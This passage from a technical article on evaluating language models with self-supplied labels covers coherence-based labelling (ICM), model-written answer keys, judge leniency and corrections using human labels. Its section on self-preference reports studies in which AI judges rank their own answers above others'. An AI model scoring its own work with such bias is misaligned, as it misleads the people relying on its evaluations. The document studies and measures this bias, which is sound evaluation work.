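Self-supplied labels also break the method of finding hard examples by misconfidence. If the model's own top choice counts as the correct label, misconfidence becomes

P(second most probable label | x) / P(most probable label | x)

which can never exceed 1. For the six replies, the values change as follows:

| Item | Gold label | Model's label | Misconfidence, gold label | Misconfidence, model's label | Chance that the model's label is wrong, if calibrated |
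|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (hot-wiring) | R | R | 0.03 | 0.03 | 3% |
| B (pancakes) | N | N | 0.04 | 0.04 | 4% |
| C (limerick) | R | R | 0.82 | 0.82 | 45% |
| D (parking fine) | N | R | 1.38 | 0.72 | 42% |
| E (lock) | R | N | 11.5 | 0.09 | 8% |
| F (share price) | N | N | 0.82 | 0.82 | 45% |

An evaluator choosing two items would take E and D with gold labels, but C and F with the model's labels, the same two that uncertainty sampling selects. E falls from first place to fourth. When a task has only two possible labels, the two methods always agree. With three or more, the ratio behaves much like the margin between the top two labels, though the rankings can differ slightly.

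A value above 1 can still occur if the labels come from a zero-shot prompt and the evaluator calculates misconfidence with demonstrations in the prompt. This means the demonstrations changed the model's answer, but it doesn't show which of the two answers is right.

The last column of the table assumes that the model is calibrated, meaning that it is right 55% of the time when it gives a label a probability of 0.55. If it is, the examples this method picks are the ones most likely to have wrong labels. The model labelled C and F correctly here, but the chance that at least one of two such labels is wrong is 1 − 0.55², or 70%. Ordinary active learning avoids this problem because a person labels the uncertain items.

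The opposite rule is to keep only the labels the model is most confident in. For A and B, the chance of at least one wrong label is only 7%. But these are the plain refusal and the pancake recipe, which don't show where the boundary lies. A cut-off at 90% confidence would also keep E, whose label is wrong. This rule reduces the number of errors, but the model is confident in the wrong labels that remain, so later checks based on its own probabilities are unlikely to find them.

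*MILES* (Tong and Gong, 2026) applies a version of this rule to reasoning problems. The model answers each question several times. If its answers agree, *MILES* uses the majority answer as the label and condenses the model's solutions into short instructions for single reasoning steps. It then uses these instructions on the questions where the answers disagreed. The instructions serve the same purpose as demonstrations, though they are not demonstrations in the strict sense.

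GPT-4.1-mini scored 66.4% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition with these instructions and 59.3% without them. On AIME 2025, it scored 60.3% with them and 53.3% without. Each competition has 30 questions, so a seven-point difference is about two questions. Tong and Gong warn that agreement may not indicate correctness when the model is weak at the task.

Instructions built from earlier problems with gold labels raised GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy from 18.5% to 36.9% on the 13 AIME 2025 questions where the model was least certain. The paper gives no result for self-labelled instructions on the same 13 questions, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the gold labels.

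### Internal Coherence Maximization

An evaluator can also judge a label by how well it fits all the others. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, developed a method for this called Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM). It turns each example into a claim for the model to label true or false, such as a mathematics question with a proposed solution. It then searches for the set of labels D with the highest score:

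U(D) = α × Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − I(D)

The sum measures mutual predictability, which is how well the model predicts each label when the others are in its prompt. I(D) counts contradictions, such as two different answers to one question that are both labelled true. The weight α is usually 50. Without I(D), the search can get a high score by giving every example the same label. This almost always happened on Alpaca, where the task is to compare two chatbot replies, but rarely on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

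There are far too many possible sets of labels to try them all, so ICM builds one up gradually:

1. Choose eight examples and label them at random.
2. Draw an example, labelled or not, and give it the label that the model finds most probable with all the other labelled examples in the prompt.
3. If this contradicts another label, try the consistent combinations for the two examples and keep the one with the best score.
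4. Keep the change if it raises U. If it lowers U by an amount d, keep it with probability exp(−d/T).
5. Repeat from step 2, gradually lowering T from 10 towards 0.01 so that the search accepts fewer bad changes.

The search took two to four steps per example on average. Because it can return to examples it has already labelled, it can correct early mistakes. Even when all eight starting labels were wrong, accuracy on TruthfulQA fell only moderately.

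Wen and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama models on the resulting labels. They compared them with models trained on gold labels, on labels from people, and on labels from GPT-4o, a stronger model. The table shows accuracy in percent:

| Task | Gold or human labels | GPT-4o's labels | ICM labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution correct? (GSM8K) | 78.1 (gold) | 75.1 | 77.0 |
| Is this answer true? (TruthfulQA) | 92.0 (gold) | 81.9 | 90.9 |
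| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? (Alpaca) | 65.5 (human) | 65.2 | 68.0 |
| Which blog post did a man write? | 80.5 (gold) | 77.0 | 79.7 |

ICM came within about a point of gold labels on three tasks and beat human labels on the fourth, Alpaca. The Alpaca comparison favours ICM somewhat, because each human training label came from one person, while each test label was the majority view of four. The GSM8K gold labels came partly from a model, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet checked the intermediate steps. On the blog posts, people were right only 60% of the time, so a model that relied on their labels would have learned mostly noise.

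These gains are much larger than one would expect from the six replies. With a zero-shot prompt, the same Llama base models scored about 48% on GSM8K, 60% on TruthfulQA and 50% on Alpaca, close to guessing. The models evidently contained knowledge that this prompt did not bring out. Self-supplied labels do repeat a model's existing beliefs, but its answers depend on the prompt, and a set of mutually consistent labels can bring out knowledge that a bare question does not.

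This is also why the starting point matters. Wen and colleagues found that starting with zero-shot predictions for every example often trapped the search in a poor solution. In the pool of six replies, the model's labels for D and E both fit the rule about sounding like a refusal. If the search changes E alone to R, the new label clashes with D's and the score may fall, so the search tends to change it back. Starting with no labels also worked badly, because the model had too little context to understand the task. As a compromise, they started with eight random labels.

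A later version for large datasets does start from the model's own zero-shot labels. It fine-tunes the model on part of the data, relabels the rest and repeats, so starting from these labels can still work if the method can revise many of them at once.

To show where ICM fails, Wen and colleagues invented a preference for poems that mention the sun. Each test item was a pair of poems, only one of which contained the word "sun", and the instructions asked only which poem was better. ICM did no better than chance. Mentioning the sun is not part of the model's concept of a good poem, so making its labels consistent with one another could not reveal the evaluator's preference. Many labelling conventions also depend partly on decisions that the model cannot infer, such as whether the evaluator counts a history of locks as a refusal.

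### Why labelling examples together helps

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of where the improvement comes from if nobody supplies any labels. In their account, the information comes from the model's original training, which taught it which answers tend to go together. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of its joint probability:

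coherence = Σ log₂ P(answer n | answers 1 to n − 1)

ICM uses a close relative of this, in which each label is conditioned on all the others instead of only the earlier ones.

They illustrate it with two questions about which sauce someone uses on burgers and on fries. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.3 to mayonnaise on both. The remaining 0.7 is split equally between four combinations, which pair mustard or something else on burgers with ketchup or something else on fries, so each has a probability of 0.175. If the model answers the questions separately, it doesn't choose mayonnaise for either, because mayonnaise has a probability of 0.3 and each alternative has 0.35. If it answers them together, mayonnaise on both is the most probable combination.

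This example also shows that the most coherent set of labels would not always have the fewest errors, even if all the model's probabilities were accurate. Mayonnaise on both is the answer most likely to be entirely right, but it is still wrong 70% of the time. On average it gets 0.6 of the two answers right, while mustard and ketchup get 0.7. Coherence helps most when one underlying fact, such as what makes a mathematical solution correct, settles many labels at once.

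### Coherent labels against equally accurate ones

Mahbub and colleagues tested coherence in prompts, without fine-tuning, on the survey task described above. They kept the example questions the same and varied the labels, which were ICM labels, gold labels, or labels about as accurate as ICM's but less coherent. To make the third kind, they randomly altered ICM's labels until coherence fell, while keeping accuracy within half a percentage point of the original.

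With ICM labels, Llama-3.1-70B scored 71.7% on GlobalOpinionQA, a survey of 13 countries, against 71.2% with gold labels. Yet only about 81% of the ICM labels were correct, averaged over the countries. The results on three other datasets were similarly close:

| Dataset | ICM labels | Gold labels |
|---|---|---|
| Views of Americans by political affiliation (OpinionQA) | 81.9% | 81.0% |
| Preferred style of reply (Persona-Tailoring) | 78.7% | 79.2% |
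| Written answers on political questions (OvertonBench, scored from 0 to 5) | 4.29 | 4.44 |

The paper gives two different figures for how much worse the incoherent labels did on GlobalOpinionQA. Its text reports a loss of about eight points, which would bring the score down to the zero-shot level of 63.9%. But its detailed results give an average of 67.0%, a loss of 4.7 points, with losses of 4.2, 8.5, 0 and 6.2 points on the four splits of the data. The direction is more certain than the size, since the incoherent labels did worse in 23 of 24 combinations of model and dataset. Wen and colleagues also found that ICM labels made better demonstrations than equally accurate labels with random errors.

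Mahbub and colleagues conclude that coherence matters more than the accuracy of individual labels. Another explanation is that the two sets of labels had errors on different questions. To lower coherence without changing accuracy, the researchers had to correct some of ICM's mistakes and add the same number of new ones. The new mistakes fell on questions that ICM had answered correctly, which were probably easier on average. A wrong label is much more misleading on a question where nearly everyone in a country agrees than on one where the country is split almost evenly. Obvious mistakes also lower coherence, so the two explanations are hard to separate in this experiment.

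It does show that accuracy alone is a poor guide to the quality of a model's labels, as it is for human labels.

The base version of each model produced the labels and the instruction-tuned version answered the test questions, so the labels were not strictly self-supplied. An evaluator who uses a chat model for both steps may get different results, especially since Mahbub and colleagues cite evidence that base models better reflect the views of different countries.

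Smaller models did less well with ICM labels. On GlobalOpinionQA, only Llama-3.1-70B matched the score it got with gold labels, while most of the other five models got half to two-thirds of the gain that gold labels gave. OLMo-3-7B, the weakest of the six, did worse with ICM labels than with no demonstrations on three of the four datasets.

### Labels can be coherent and wrong

None of these experiments shows that coherent labels are true. The six replies illustrate how the search could settle on wrong ones. Suppose that, with the other five labels in the prompt, the model gives the gold labels of D and E probabilities of 0.45 and 0.30, and its own labels for them 0.80 and 0.95. Suppose also that the other four labels are equally predictable either way. The gold labels then add log 0.45 + log 0.30 = −2.00 to the sum in ICM's score, while the wrong labels add log 0.80 + log 0.95 = −0.27. ICM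 would score the wrong labels higher because together they follow a rule that makes each one easier for the model to predict from the others.

The contradiction count would not prevent this, because labelling every apology as a refusal involves no contradiction. The count could detect two incompatible labels for the same reply, but with one label per reply, it wouldn't even stop ICM from labelling all six replies N.

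Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) deliberately looked for such failures in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. One method they tested, bootstrapped few-shot prompting, is related to ICM but takes less compute. The model labels some examples, the labelled examples become demonstrations for the next round of labelling, and this repeats several times. They cite earlier work in which this method's labels were about as accurate as ICM's.

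They argue that the usual test datasets make such methods look better than they are, for three reasons. Truth is the most prominent feature of the examples, the labels are evenly balanced, and every question has a definite answer. They built datasets without these advantages:

- In one, each mathematics problem had a right and a wrong solution, and one of the two, chosen at random, had extra punctuation, a change of tense or a character's endorsement. In another, political statements could be sorted by whether they were true or by which side they favoured.
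- In the second group, the share of correct or harmless examples varied. One version of a test for malicious computer commands had 99% safe examples, and another had nothing else.
- The third mixed mathematics with political value judgements, for which a good method should report low confidence.

All the existing methods did significantly worse on these datasets, and none was reliable on any of the three problems. On the political statements, most methods sorted by political side even when prompted about truth. Something similar happens with D and E, where the refusing tone is more prominent than whether the chatbot provided what was asked for.

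Qiu and colleagues respond to the objection that their approach might find a coherent falsehood, such as a conspiracy theory. They argue that most falsehoods conflict with something in the model's training data, which lowers their coherence, but concede that this may not always be enough to single out the truth. Their reply is more convincing for facts than for conventions, because a false claim about chemistry conflicts with thousands of other texts, while a mistaken idea of what an evaluator means by "refusal" may conflict with none.

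Their own experiment also shows that more coherence isn't always better. Llama 3.2 1B repeatedly answered 100 questions from GSM8K, using its earlier answers to other questions as demonstrations. Over 40 rounds, average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6%, but the best round in each run, which came around the 20th, averaged 45.9%. Some of this difference comes from picking the best of 40 noisy results. Still, some runs collapsed in preliminary trials, and the researchers suspect that the model had settled on coherent but inaccurate answers. They recommend stopping early, which requires some gold labels to detect when accuracy starts to fall.

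Training on self-supplied labels can make this much worse. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a small Qwen model that trained on its own majority answers to AIME 2025 problems, nearly all of which were wrong. The model grew more consistent during training until it gave the same answer almost every time, and its accuracy fell to zero. Demonstrations in a prompt don't change the model's weights, so an evaluator can undo the damage by deleting them. But the example shows that a model can agree with itself more often while becoming less accurate.

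### Adding self-labelled examples to a few gold ones

Many evaluators have a few gold labels and a large unlabelled pool. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MAPLE*, started with 20 gold-labelled demonstrations and added 20 to 100 that a language model had labelled. Their selection method links similar examples in a network. It chooses unlabelled examples with many short connections to the gold-labelled ones, and then drops the demonstrations with the weakest connections to each test question. These are the results for Gemini 1.5 Flash, in percent:

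| Task | 20 added at random | 100 added at random | 20 added by MAPLE | 100 added by MAPLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer requests (BANKING77) | 76.7 | 77.8 | 77.0 | 80.8 |
| Reasoning about dates | 52.1 | 56.4 | 54.3 | 58.4 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 36.2 | 33.1 | 37.7 | 37.4 |

More model-labelled examples helped on dates and, with MAPLE, on customer requests. On GPQA, adding more at random lowered accuracy by 3 points, and MAPLE prevented this loss but did not improve accuracy. These results are unsurprising if Gemini 1.5 Flash supplied the labels itself, because a model that gets about 35% of such questions right would mislabel about two-thirds of them. Self-labelling therefore helps least on the tasks where the model most needs help. With the total fixed at 120 demonstrations, replacing model-supplied labels with gold ones generally raised scores.

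A model can also write entire demonstrations, including the questions. Li, Wang and Li (2023), in *Are Human-Generated Demonstrations Necessary for In-Context Learning?*, asked GPT-3.5 to invent several problems similar to each test question, solve them step by step, and then answer the test question. With its own demonstrations, GPT-3.5 scored 33.5% on MATH and 77.0% on GSM8K, compared with 31.2% and 77.4% with hand-written ones. GPT-4 did about equally well with both kinds. These are old models, and newer ones seldom need demonstrations for such problems.

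The researchers then checked the invented demonstrations for 40 GSM8K questions. All five demonstrations were correct for 13 of the 20 questions that GPT-3.5 answered correctly, but for only 2 of the 20 that it got wrong. Bad demonstrations may have caused some of the wrong answers. But the model probably also writes worse solutions to problems that resemble a hard question, so the question's difficulty could explain both the bad demonstrations and the wrong answer. Some invented problems were also too easy, which may have led the model to underestimate the difficulty of the test question.

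Weaker models did worse with their own demonstrations than with hand-written ones. *From Cross-Task Examples to In-Task Prompts* (2025) found the same problem with two similar methods on Llama 2 7B, mainly because the model did not understand the task well enough from the description to invent good examples.

### What the score measures

If the test set has gold labels, a score obtained with self-labelled demonstrations still measures accuracy, but it depends on the unlabelled pool and the labelling method as well as the model. An ICM search may make hundreds or thousands of model calls before the first test question, so the evaluator should report the labelling method and the amount of computation as well as the number of demonstrations. If the model's labels also serve as the answer key, the score no longer measures accuracy, as the next section explains.

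When the model under test labels its own demonstrations, its score measures much the same thing as a zero-shot score, which is what the model can do without being shown how to label anything. A high score is good evidence of ability, but a low score is harder to interpret because the model may be unable to do the task or may be consistently following a different rule from the evaluator's.

Gold labels on the same demonstrations help tell these apart. Suppose the refusal classifier scores 80% with its own labels and 90% with gold ones. The 10-point gap shows that the gold labels contained information the model could use but had not supplied itself. If both scores are 80%, the gold labels added no information the model could use. This comparison is fair only if both prompts use the same examples in the same order, as in the experiment by Mahbub and colleagues.

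### When a small gold-labelled sample is indispensable

Self-supplied labels save almost no work when a prompt has a few fixed demonstrations. They are more useful when a prompt has hundreds of demonstrations, when a retriever selects them from a large pool, or when people can't judge the answers reliably.

Even then, an evaluator needs some gold labels if the labels follow a local convention, if one label is rare, or if the model might find a superficial feature easier to follow than the intended one. The refusal task has all three problems. The evaluator also needs gold labels to decide when to stop a search for coherence and to tell whether the self-labelled examples help at all.

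The benefit of human checking depends on which examples people check. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) found that models trained on their own labels could avoid collapse if people corrected the right errors, but not if they corrected other examples. The earlier result for Nigeria, where human answers to the least predictable questions helped most, is consistent with this. But an evaluator who checks only low-confidence labels will miss errors like E, so they should also check some randomly chosen examples, including ones on which the model is confident.

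A random check has to be large enough to find errors that follow a pattern. Suppose 5% of the pool consists of replies that change the subject, for example to the history of locks, and the model confidently mislabels all of them. The chance that a random sample of n replies contains at least one is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 64% for 20 replies and 95% for 60. An evaluator who already suspects this kind of error can check for it faster by searching the pool for such replies and labeling ten of them by hand.

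## What happens when a model supplies the labels used for scoring?

When a model supplies the labels, the score measures agreement with that model. A model scored against its own labels therefore gets 100%, however many mistakes it makes. Model judges that score free-text answers can favour their own answers, and the demonstrations in their prompts can make them much too lenient. A sample of human labels can correct the average score, but with a weak judge the corrected score may be no more precise than one based on the human labels alone.

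### An answer key written by a model

A wrong label in a demonstration affects the score only by changing the model's answers, but a wrong label in the answer key changes the score even if the answers stay the same. Suppose an evaluator uses the refusal classifier's labels as the key for the pool of six replies. The classifier scores six out of six, although it misclassified D and E. A perfect classifier scores four out of six, because the key is wrong on those two replies.

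For a larger test with two possible labels, let a be the true accuracy of the model under test and r the accuracy of the key. An answer counts as correct if it matches the key. This happens when both are right and also when both are wrong, because with two labels there is only one wrong answer to give. If the errors are independent, these cases have probabilities ar and (1 − a)(1 − r), so

measured accuracy = ar + (1 − a)(1 − r)

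Suppose model A is 90% accurate and supplies the labels used as the answer key for a set of two-choice questions. Model B is 92% accurate, and its errors are independent of A's. A scores 100% if it gives the same answers again. B matches the key when both models are right or both are wrong, so it scores 0.92 × 0.90 + 0.08 × 0.10 = 0.836, or 83.6%. B scores 16.4 points lower than A even though it is more accurate.

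If a third model with 90% accuracy supplied the answer key, and its errors were independent of A's and B's, B would still rank above A. A would score 82.0% and B 83.6%, so the true gap of 2 points would shrink to 1.6. A perfect model would score only 90%, so such a key becomes less useful as the models under test improve.

Independence is unrealistic, though, because models tend to find the same questions hard. Let s be the share of questions that both the model and the key get wrong. They are then both right on a + r − 1 + s of the questions, and the general formula is

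measured accuracy = a + r − 1 + 2s

B's measured accuracy therefore depends heavily on how many of its errors are also in the key:

| Questions that B and the key both get wrong | B's measured accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 82.0% |
| 0.8% (independent errors) | 83.6% |
| 5% | 92.0% |
| 8% (all of B's errors) | 98.0% |

A model scores too high if it shares more than half of the key's errors, and too low if it shares fewer than half. Suppose model C is a close relative of A with a true accuracy of 88%, and that it makes 8 of A's 10 errors in every 100 questions. C scores 94% against A's key, 10 points above B, although its true accuracy is 4 points lower than B's.

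With more than two labels, the model and the key can both be wrong and still disagree. With four options and independent, evenly spread errors, B scores 83.1% instead of 83.6%. Shared errors raise the score only when the model and the key give the same wrong answer.

Researchers have found a similar bias when models write whole benchmarks. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025), each model wrote a translation test and scored the translations, and each model ranked first on its own benchmark. The bias was larger than when a model only wrote the test, so the scoring added to it. *Silencer* (2025) had seven models write and take tests of mathematics and language understanding, and also found that models had an advantage on their own tests.

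### Do judges favour their own answers?

A judge that scores its own answers could favour them in a similar way, which researchers call self-preference. This bias is hard to measure because the judge's answers may really be better. A judge that got a question wrong may also be unable to tell which of two answers is right, and will then sometimes pick its own by chance.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separated self-preference from this kind of guessing. They took questions on which the judge's own answer was wrong or inferior, and measured how likely the judge was to prefer it to a better answer. They then replaced the judge's answer with an equally unsuccessful one from another model and measured again. Only the difference counts as self-preference. These are some of their results:

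| Judge and task | Probability of choosing its own worse answer | Difference from another model's worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, mathematics (MATH-500) | 28.3% | −2.1 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B, mathematics (MATH-500) | 54.1% | +20.0 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B, general knowledge (MMLU) | 65.4% | +23.3 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, translation | 42.4% | +3.1 points |
| GPT-4, news summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | 49.2% | −17.8 points |

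Across 37,448 comparisons, the judges' general difficulty in telling good answers from bad ones accounted for an average of 89.6% of the apparent self-preference. About half of the earlier findings lost statistical significance.

Individual judges differed widely from the averages. On MATH-500, the apparent bias fell by 98.8% on average, partly because some judges turned out to disfavour their own answers. Qwen2.5-72B still favoured its own by 20 points, although this figure comes from only 20 questions. Most of these judges are also much less capable than current models.

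In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), Chae, Kim and colleagues tested ten newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, on a task with no model-written text. Each model repeatedly chose 20 story elements from a list of 200. Every model then rated all the selections from 1 to 7, with no indication of which model had made each one. Seven of the ten rated their own selections higher on average.

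Chae and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge. This gap then disappeared, with a remaining difference of 0.003 points, when they excluded two judges that used just two neighbouring scores for at least 81% of their ratings. With all ten judges, the adjusted difference was 0.18 points. A further analysis that let the bias vary between judges found no significant effect on average, but substantial variation between judges.

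Telling the judges who had made a selection had a clearer effect. They rated selections about 0.4 points higher when the prompt called them "your own selection" than when it attributed them to another language model, whoever had actually made them. Hiding authorship is therefore a sensible precaution, though it does not remove self-preference that comes from the text itself. Chae and colleagues could not detect this kind of bias because their task had no text in which a model could favour its own style.

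Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, found self-preference in long medical answers. Eight recent models answered 620 questions from practising physicians, and each then ranked all eight answers with the models' names hidden. Ansari and colleagues compared the rank each judge gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it.

Every judge ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average out of a possible seven. The gap ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen3.8-27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It was about as large when the judges had no scoring criteria, and slightly smaller (1.15 places instead of 1.24 on the same questions) when they could see the names. In simulated consultations with patients, it was between 0.53 and 0.62 places.

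Guessing could explain part of the gap for the two Qwen models. The judges as a group ranked these models' answers close to last, and a judge that ranks partly at random moves bad answers toward the middle. But guessing cannot explain GPT-5.6 Sol's result, because that model's answers were already near the middle, with an average rank of 4.30. Claude Opus 5's gap of 0.97 places may understate its preference for its own answers. The other judges placed those answers second on average, so Claude Opus 5 could rank them only about one place higher.

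Still, these results do not show that the judges were wrong. A model that rates a certain treatment highest will recommend it as a doctor and score it well as a judge, and that treatment may be the best one. Physicians could settle this, but they have not finished reviewing the answers. Either way, the effect is a problem for comparing models, because the ranking depends on which model does the judging.

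Together, the studies suggest that self-preference is strongest on open-ended questions, where an answer can be good in several ways. *Play Favorites* (2025) found little or no self-preference in most GPT, Claude and Mistral judges, but more on open-ended questions than on summaries. An evaluator can reduce self-preference by using several judges from different developers and leaving out each model's verdicts on its own answers.

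### How demonstrations can make a judge lenient

A judge can also be biased for or against all answers, whoever wrote them. The video question answering experiment by Ahmad and colleagues shows how strongly demonstrations can cause this bias. Llama-3.1-8B judged the same 200 answers per dataset with different sets of four demonstrations, choosing "Yes" or "No" for each answer according to which was more probable.

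Two people labelled the same answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. They agreed on 85% of the NExT-QA answers and 86% of the MSVD-QA answers, and Claude Opus 4.7 settled the rest. The "human consensus" therefore depends on a model for about one answer in seven. It accepted 56.5% of the answers on NExT-QA and 63.5% on MSVD-QA. The judge's verdicts compare as follows:

| Dataset | Demonstrations marked Yes | Judge accepted | False accepts | False rejects |
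|---|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-QA | 1 of 4 | 58.0% | 33 | 30 |
| NExT-QA | 2 of 4 | 55.5% | 40 | 42 |
| NExT-QA | 2 of 4 (another set) | 55.0% | 33 | 36 |
| NExT-QA | 3 of 4 | 86.0% | 66 | 7 |
| MSVD-QA | 1 of 4 | 64.0% | 31 | 30 |
| MSVD-QA | 2 of 4 | 61.5% | 35 | 39 |
| MSVD-QA | 2 of 4 (another set) | 66.0% | 32 | 27 |
| MSVD-QA | 3 of 4 | 83.0% | 52 | 13 |

With three demonstrations marked Yes, the judge's acceptance rate was 29.5 percentage points above the human consensus on NExT-QA and 19.5 points above it on MSVD-QA. The rate barely changed when three demonstrations were marked No. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that lopsided demonstrations can inflate a score but not lower it, at least within the range they tested.

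They suggest that the judge is already biased toward Yes, so extra Yes labels increase this bias while extra No labels only cancel it. This is hard to reconcile with the NExT-QA results, where, with balanced demonstrations, the judge accepted slightly fewer answers than people did. The explanation could be tested with the judge's probabilities for Yes and No, but the researchers did not record them.

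The evidence for the asymmetry is also thin, because only one set of demonstrations leaned toward Yes and only one toward No. The set with three Yes labels also had a different mix of questions, with two about the order of events and one about causes, while the other sets had one about order and two about causes. Ahmad and colleagues reply that scores differed by only about 9 points between question types, too little to explain a jump of 20 to 30. But they compared types of test questions, which is weak evidence of how the types of questions in the demonstrations affect a judge.

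An experiment with one demonstration per set gives their account some support. Sets with a demonstration marked Yes scored higher than sets with one marked No, by 5.1 points on NExT-QA and 7.4 on MSVD-QA. One of the Yes sets, whose four-demonstration version had the usual mix of questions, scored higher than both No sets on each dataset. But the experiment included only two sets of each kind.

On the full NExT-QA test, five of these single-demonstration draws gave scores from 53.1% to 71.2%, a spread of 18 points, compared with 55.1% for the zero-shot prompt. An evaluator who had tried only the best draw would have reported a gain of 16.1 points. The average gain was 5.9 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero with five draws. The demonstration was in the prompts of both the answering model and the judge, so the spread combines its effects on both. This spread is much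 larger than the typical variation between draws on tasks without a judge.

### A matching rate can hide many errors

The judge with balanced demonstrations misjudged 82 of the 200 NExT-QA answers, or 41%. It wrongly accepted 40 and wrongly rejected 42. Because these errors nearly cancel, the judge accepted 55.5% of the answers, close to the 56.5% that people accepted. A judge that accepted 55.5% of the answers at random would misjudge about 49% of them.

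The lenient judge actually made fewer errors, 73 in all, but nearly all of them were false accepts. Its demonstrations seem to have changed how readily it said Yes and not how well it could tell good answers from bad ones. To see this, compare how often each judge accepted the answers that people accepted and the answers that people rejected:

| Demonstrations marked Yes (NExT-QA) | Accepted, of 113 good answers | Accepted, of 87 bad answers | Difference |
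|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 4 | 63% | 46% | 17 points |
| 3 of 4 | 94% | 76% | 18 points |

The other balanced set and the set with three No labels did better, with differences of 30 and 36 points. Balancing the labels is still a good precaution against a lenient judge, but it does not make the judge reliable.

Whether the judge's errors cancel out also depends on the model being scored. If the balanced judge in the table kept the same error rates for other models, it would accept about 59% of the answers from a model that is right 80% of the time and 51% from one that is right 30% of the time. The measured gap between the two models would be about 8 points, although the true gap is 50.

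Better judges can also make errors that partly cancel out. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of recommendations for items that may not exist in a catalogue, reports a judge with 8 false positives and 16 false negatives, which together shifted the overall rate by only 4 points.

Balanced demonstrations can also change a judge's strictness. Raad, Morssy and colleagues (2026), in *UDHRBench*, asked four judges whether chatbot replies complied with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They added two compliant and two non-compliant demonstrations to the prompt, one of each pair a borderline case, and removed these four from the test. The table shows the errors on about 3,350 replies for three of the judges:

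| Judge | False alarms, zero-shot | False alarms, four demonstrations | Missed violations, zero-shot | Missed violations, four demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 252 | 215 | 112 | 129 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 153 | 135 | 229 | 258 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 195 | 145 | 198 | 206 |

GPT-4o-mini, Gemini and Grok all became more lenient, raising fewer false alarms but missing more violations. Fanar, a Qatari model that had missed most violations, became stricter. Total errors fell a little for GPT-4o-mini and Gemini and rose slightly for Grok, which supports Raad and colleagues' view that the demonstrations mainly moved the judges' thresholds.

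The judges also disagreed about replies that people had labelled partly compliant. Without demonstrations, GPT-4o-mini labelled 62% of them violations, while Fanar labelled 91% compliant. The four demonstrations narrowed this disagreement but did not change the order of the judges. Judges could easily differ as much over partial refusals, so an evaluator needs human labels to find out how a particular judge classifies them.

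### Two corrections that use human labels

With a random sample of human labels, an evaluator can estimate how often the judge errs and correct the average score. Suppose the judge decides whether a chatbot refused each of 2,000 harmful requests, and it marks 69% of the replies as refusals. People then label another 200 replies drawn at random from the same chatbot, and the judge labels those as well:

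| Human label | Judge says refusal | Judge says not a refusal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 108 | 12 | 120 |
| Not a refusal | 24 | 56 | 80 |

The judge correctly labels 90% of the refusals (its sensitivity, q₁) and 70% of the other replies (its specificity, q₀). It may be labelling replies like item D, the apology followed by full instructions, as refusals.

The Rogan-Gladen formula, which two epidemiologists published in 1978 for imperfect medical tests, uses these two rates. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to judges. If θ is the true share of refusals, the judge marks this share of replies as refusals:

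p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

The formula for a model-written key is the special case in which q₁ and q₀ are equal. Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

In the example, θ = (0.69 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.39/0.60, or 65%. The 69% figure was too high because the judge labeled more non-refusals as refusals than the reverse. With these error rates, the two kinds of mistake would cancel out if the true share were 75%, and above that the judge's figure would be too low.

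Prediction-powered inference takes a simpler route. It measures how far the judge's average is off on the human-labelled sample and subtracts that from the judge's average on the large set:

θ = p − (judge's share in the sample − human share in the sample)

In the sample, the judge marked 132 of the 200 replies as refusals and people marked 120, so the judge's refusal rate was 6 percentage points too high. The corrected estimate is 69 − 6 = 63%.

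The estimates of 65% and 63% differ because of sampling error. The variance formulas in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) give a standard error of 4.6 points for Rogan-Gladen and 3.1 for prediction-powered inference. The 200 human labels alone give an estimate of 60% with a standard error of 3.5 points, so in this example the Rogan-Gladen estimate is less precise than one that ignores the judge.

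A refinement called PPI++ chooses how much weight to give the judge:

θ = human share in the sample + λ × (p − judge's share in the sample)

At λ = 1 this is ordinary prediction-powered inference, and at λ = 0 it uses only the human labels. The best λ here is about 0.58, which gives an estimate of 62% with a standard error of 2.8 points. An evaluator would need about 308 human labels to get the same precision without a judge, so the judge's 2,000 labels add as much precision as about 108 more human labels would.

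### Why a weak judge gives an imprecise estimate

The Rogan-Gladen formula divides by q₀ + q₁ − 1, known as Youden's J. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that marks refusals and other replies as refusals equally often. If J is 0.2, a true difference of 10 points between two chatbots' refusal rates appears as only 2 points in the judge's labels. Dividing by 0.2 recovers the true difference but also multiplies the random error by five.

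The following standard errors, in percentage points, assume a true refusal rate of 60%, 2,000 replies with only the judge's label and 200 more with human labels. The judge is equally accurate on refusals and other replies:

| Judge's accuracy | J | Rogan-Gladen | Prediction-powered inference | PPI++ | Human labels alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.9 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 3.5 |
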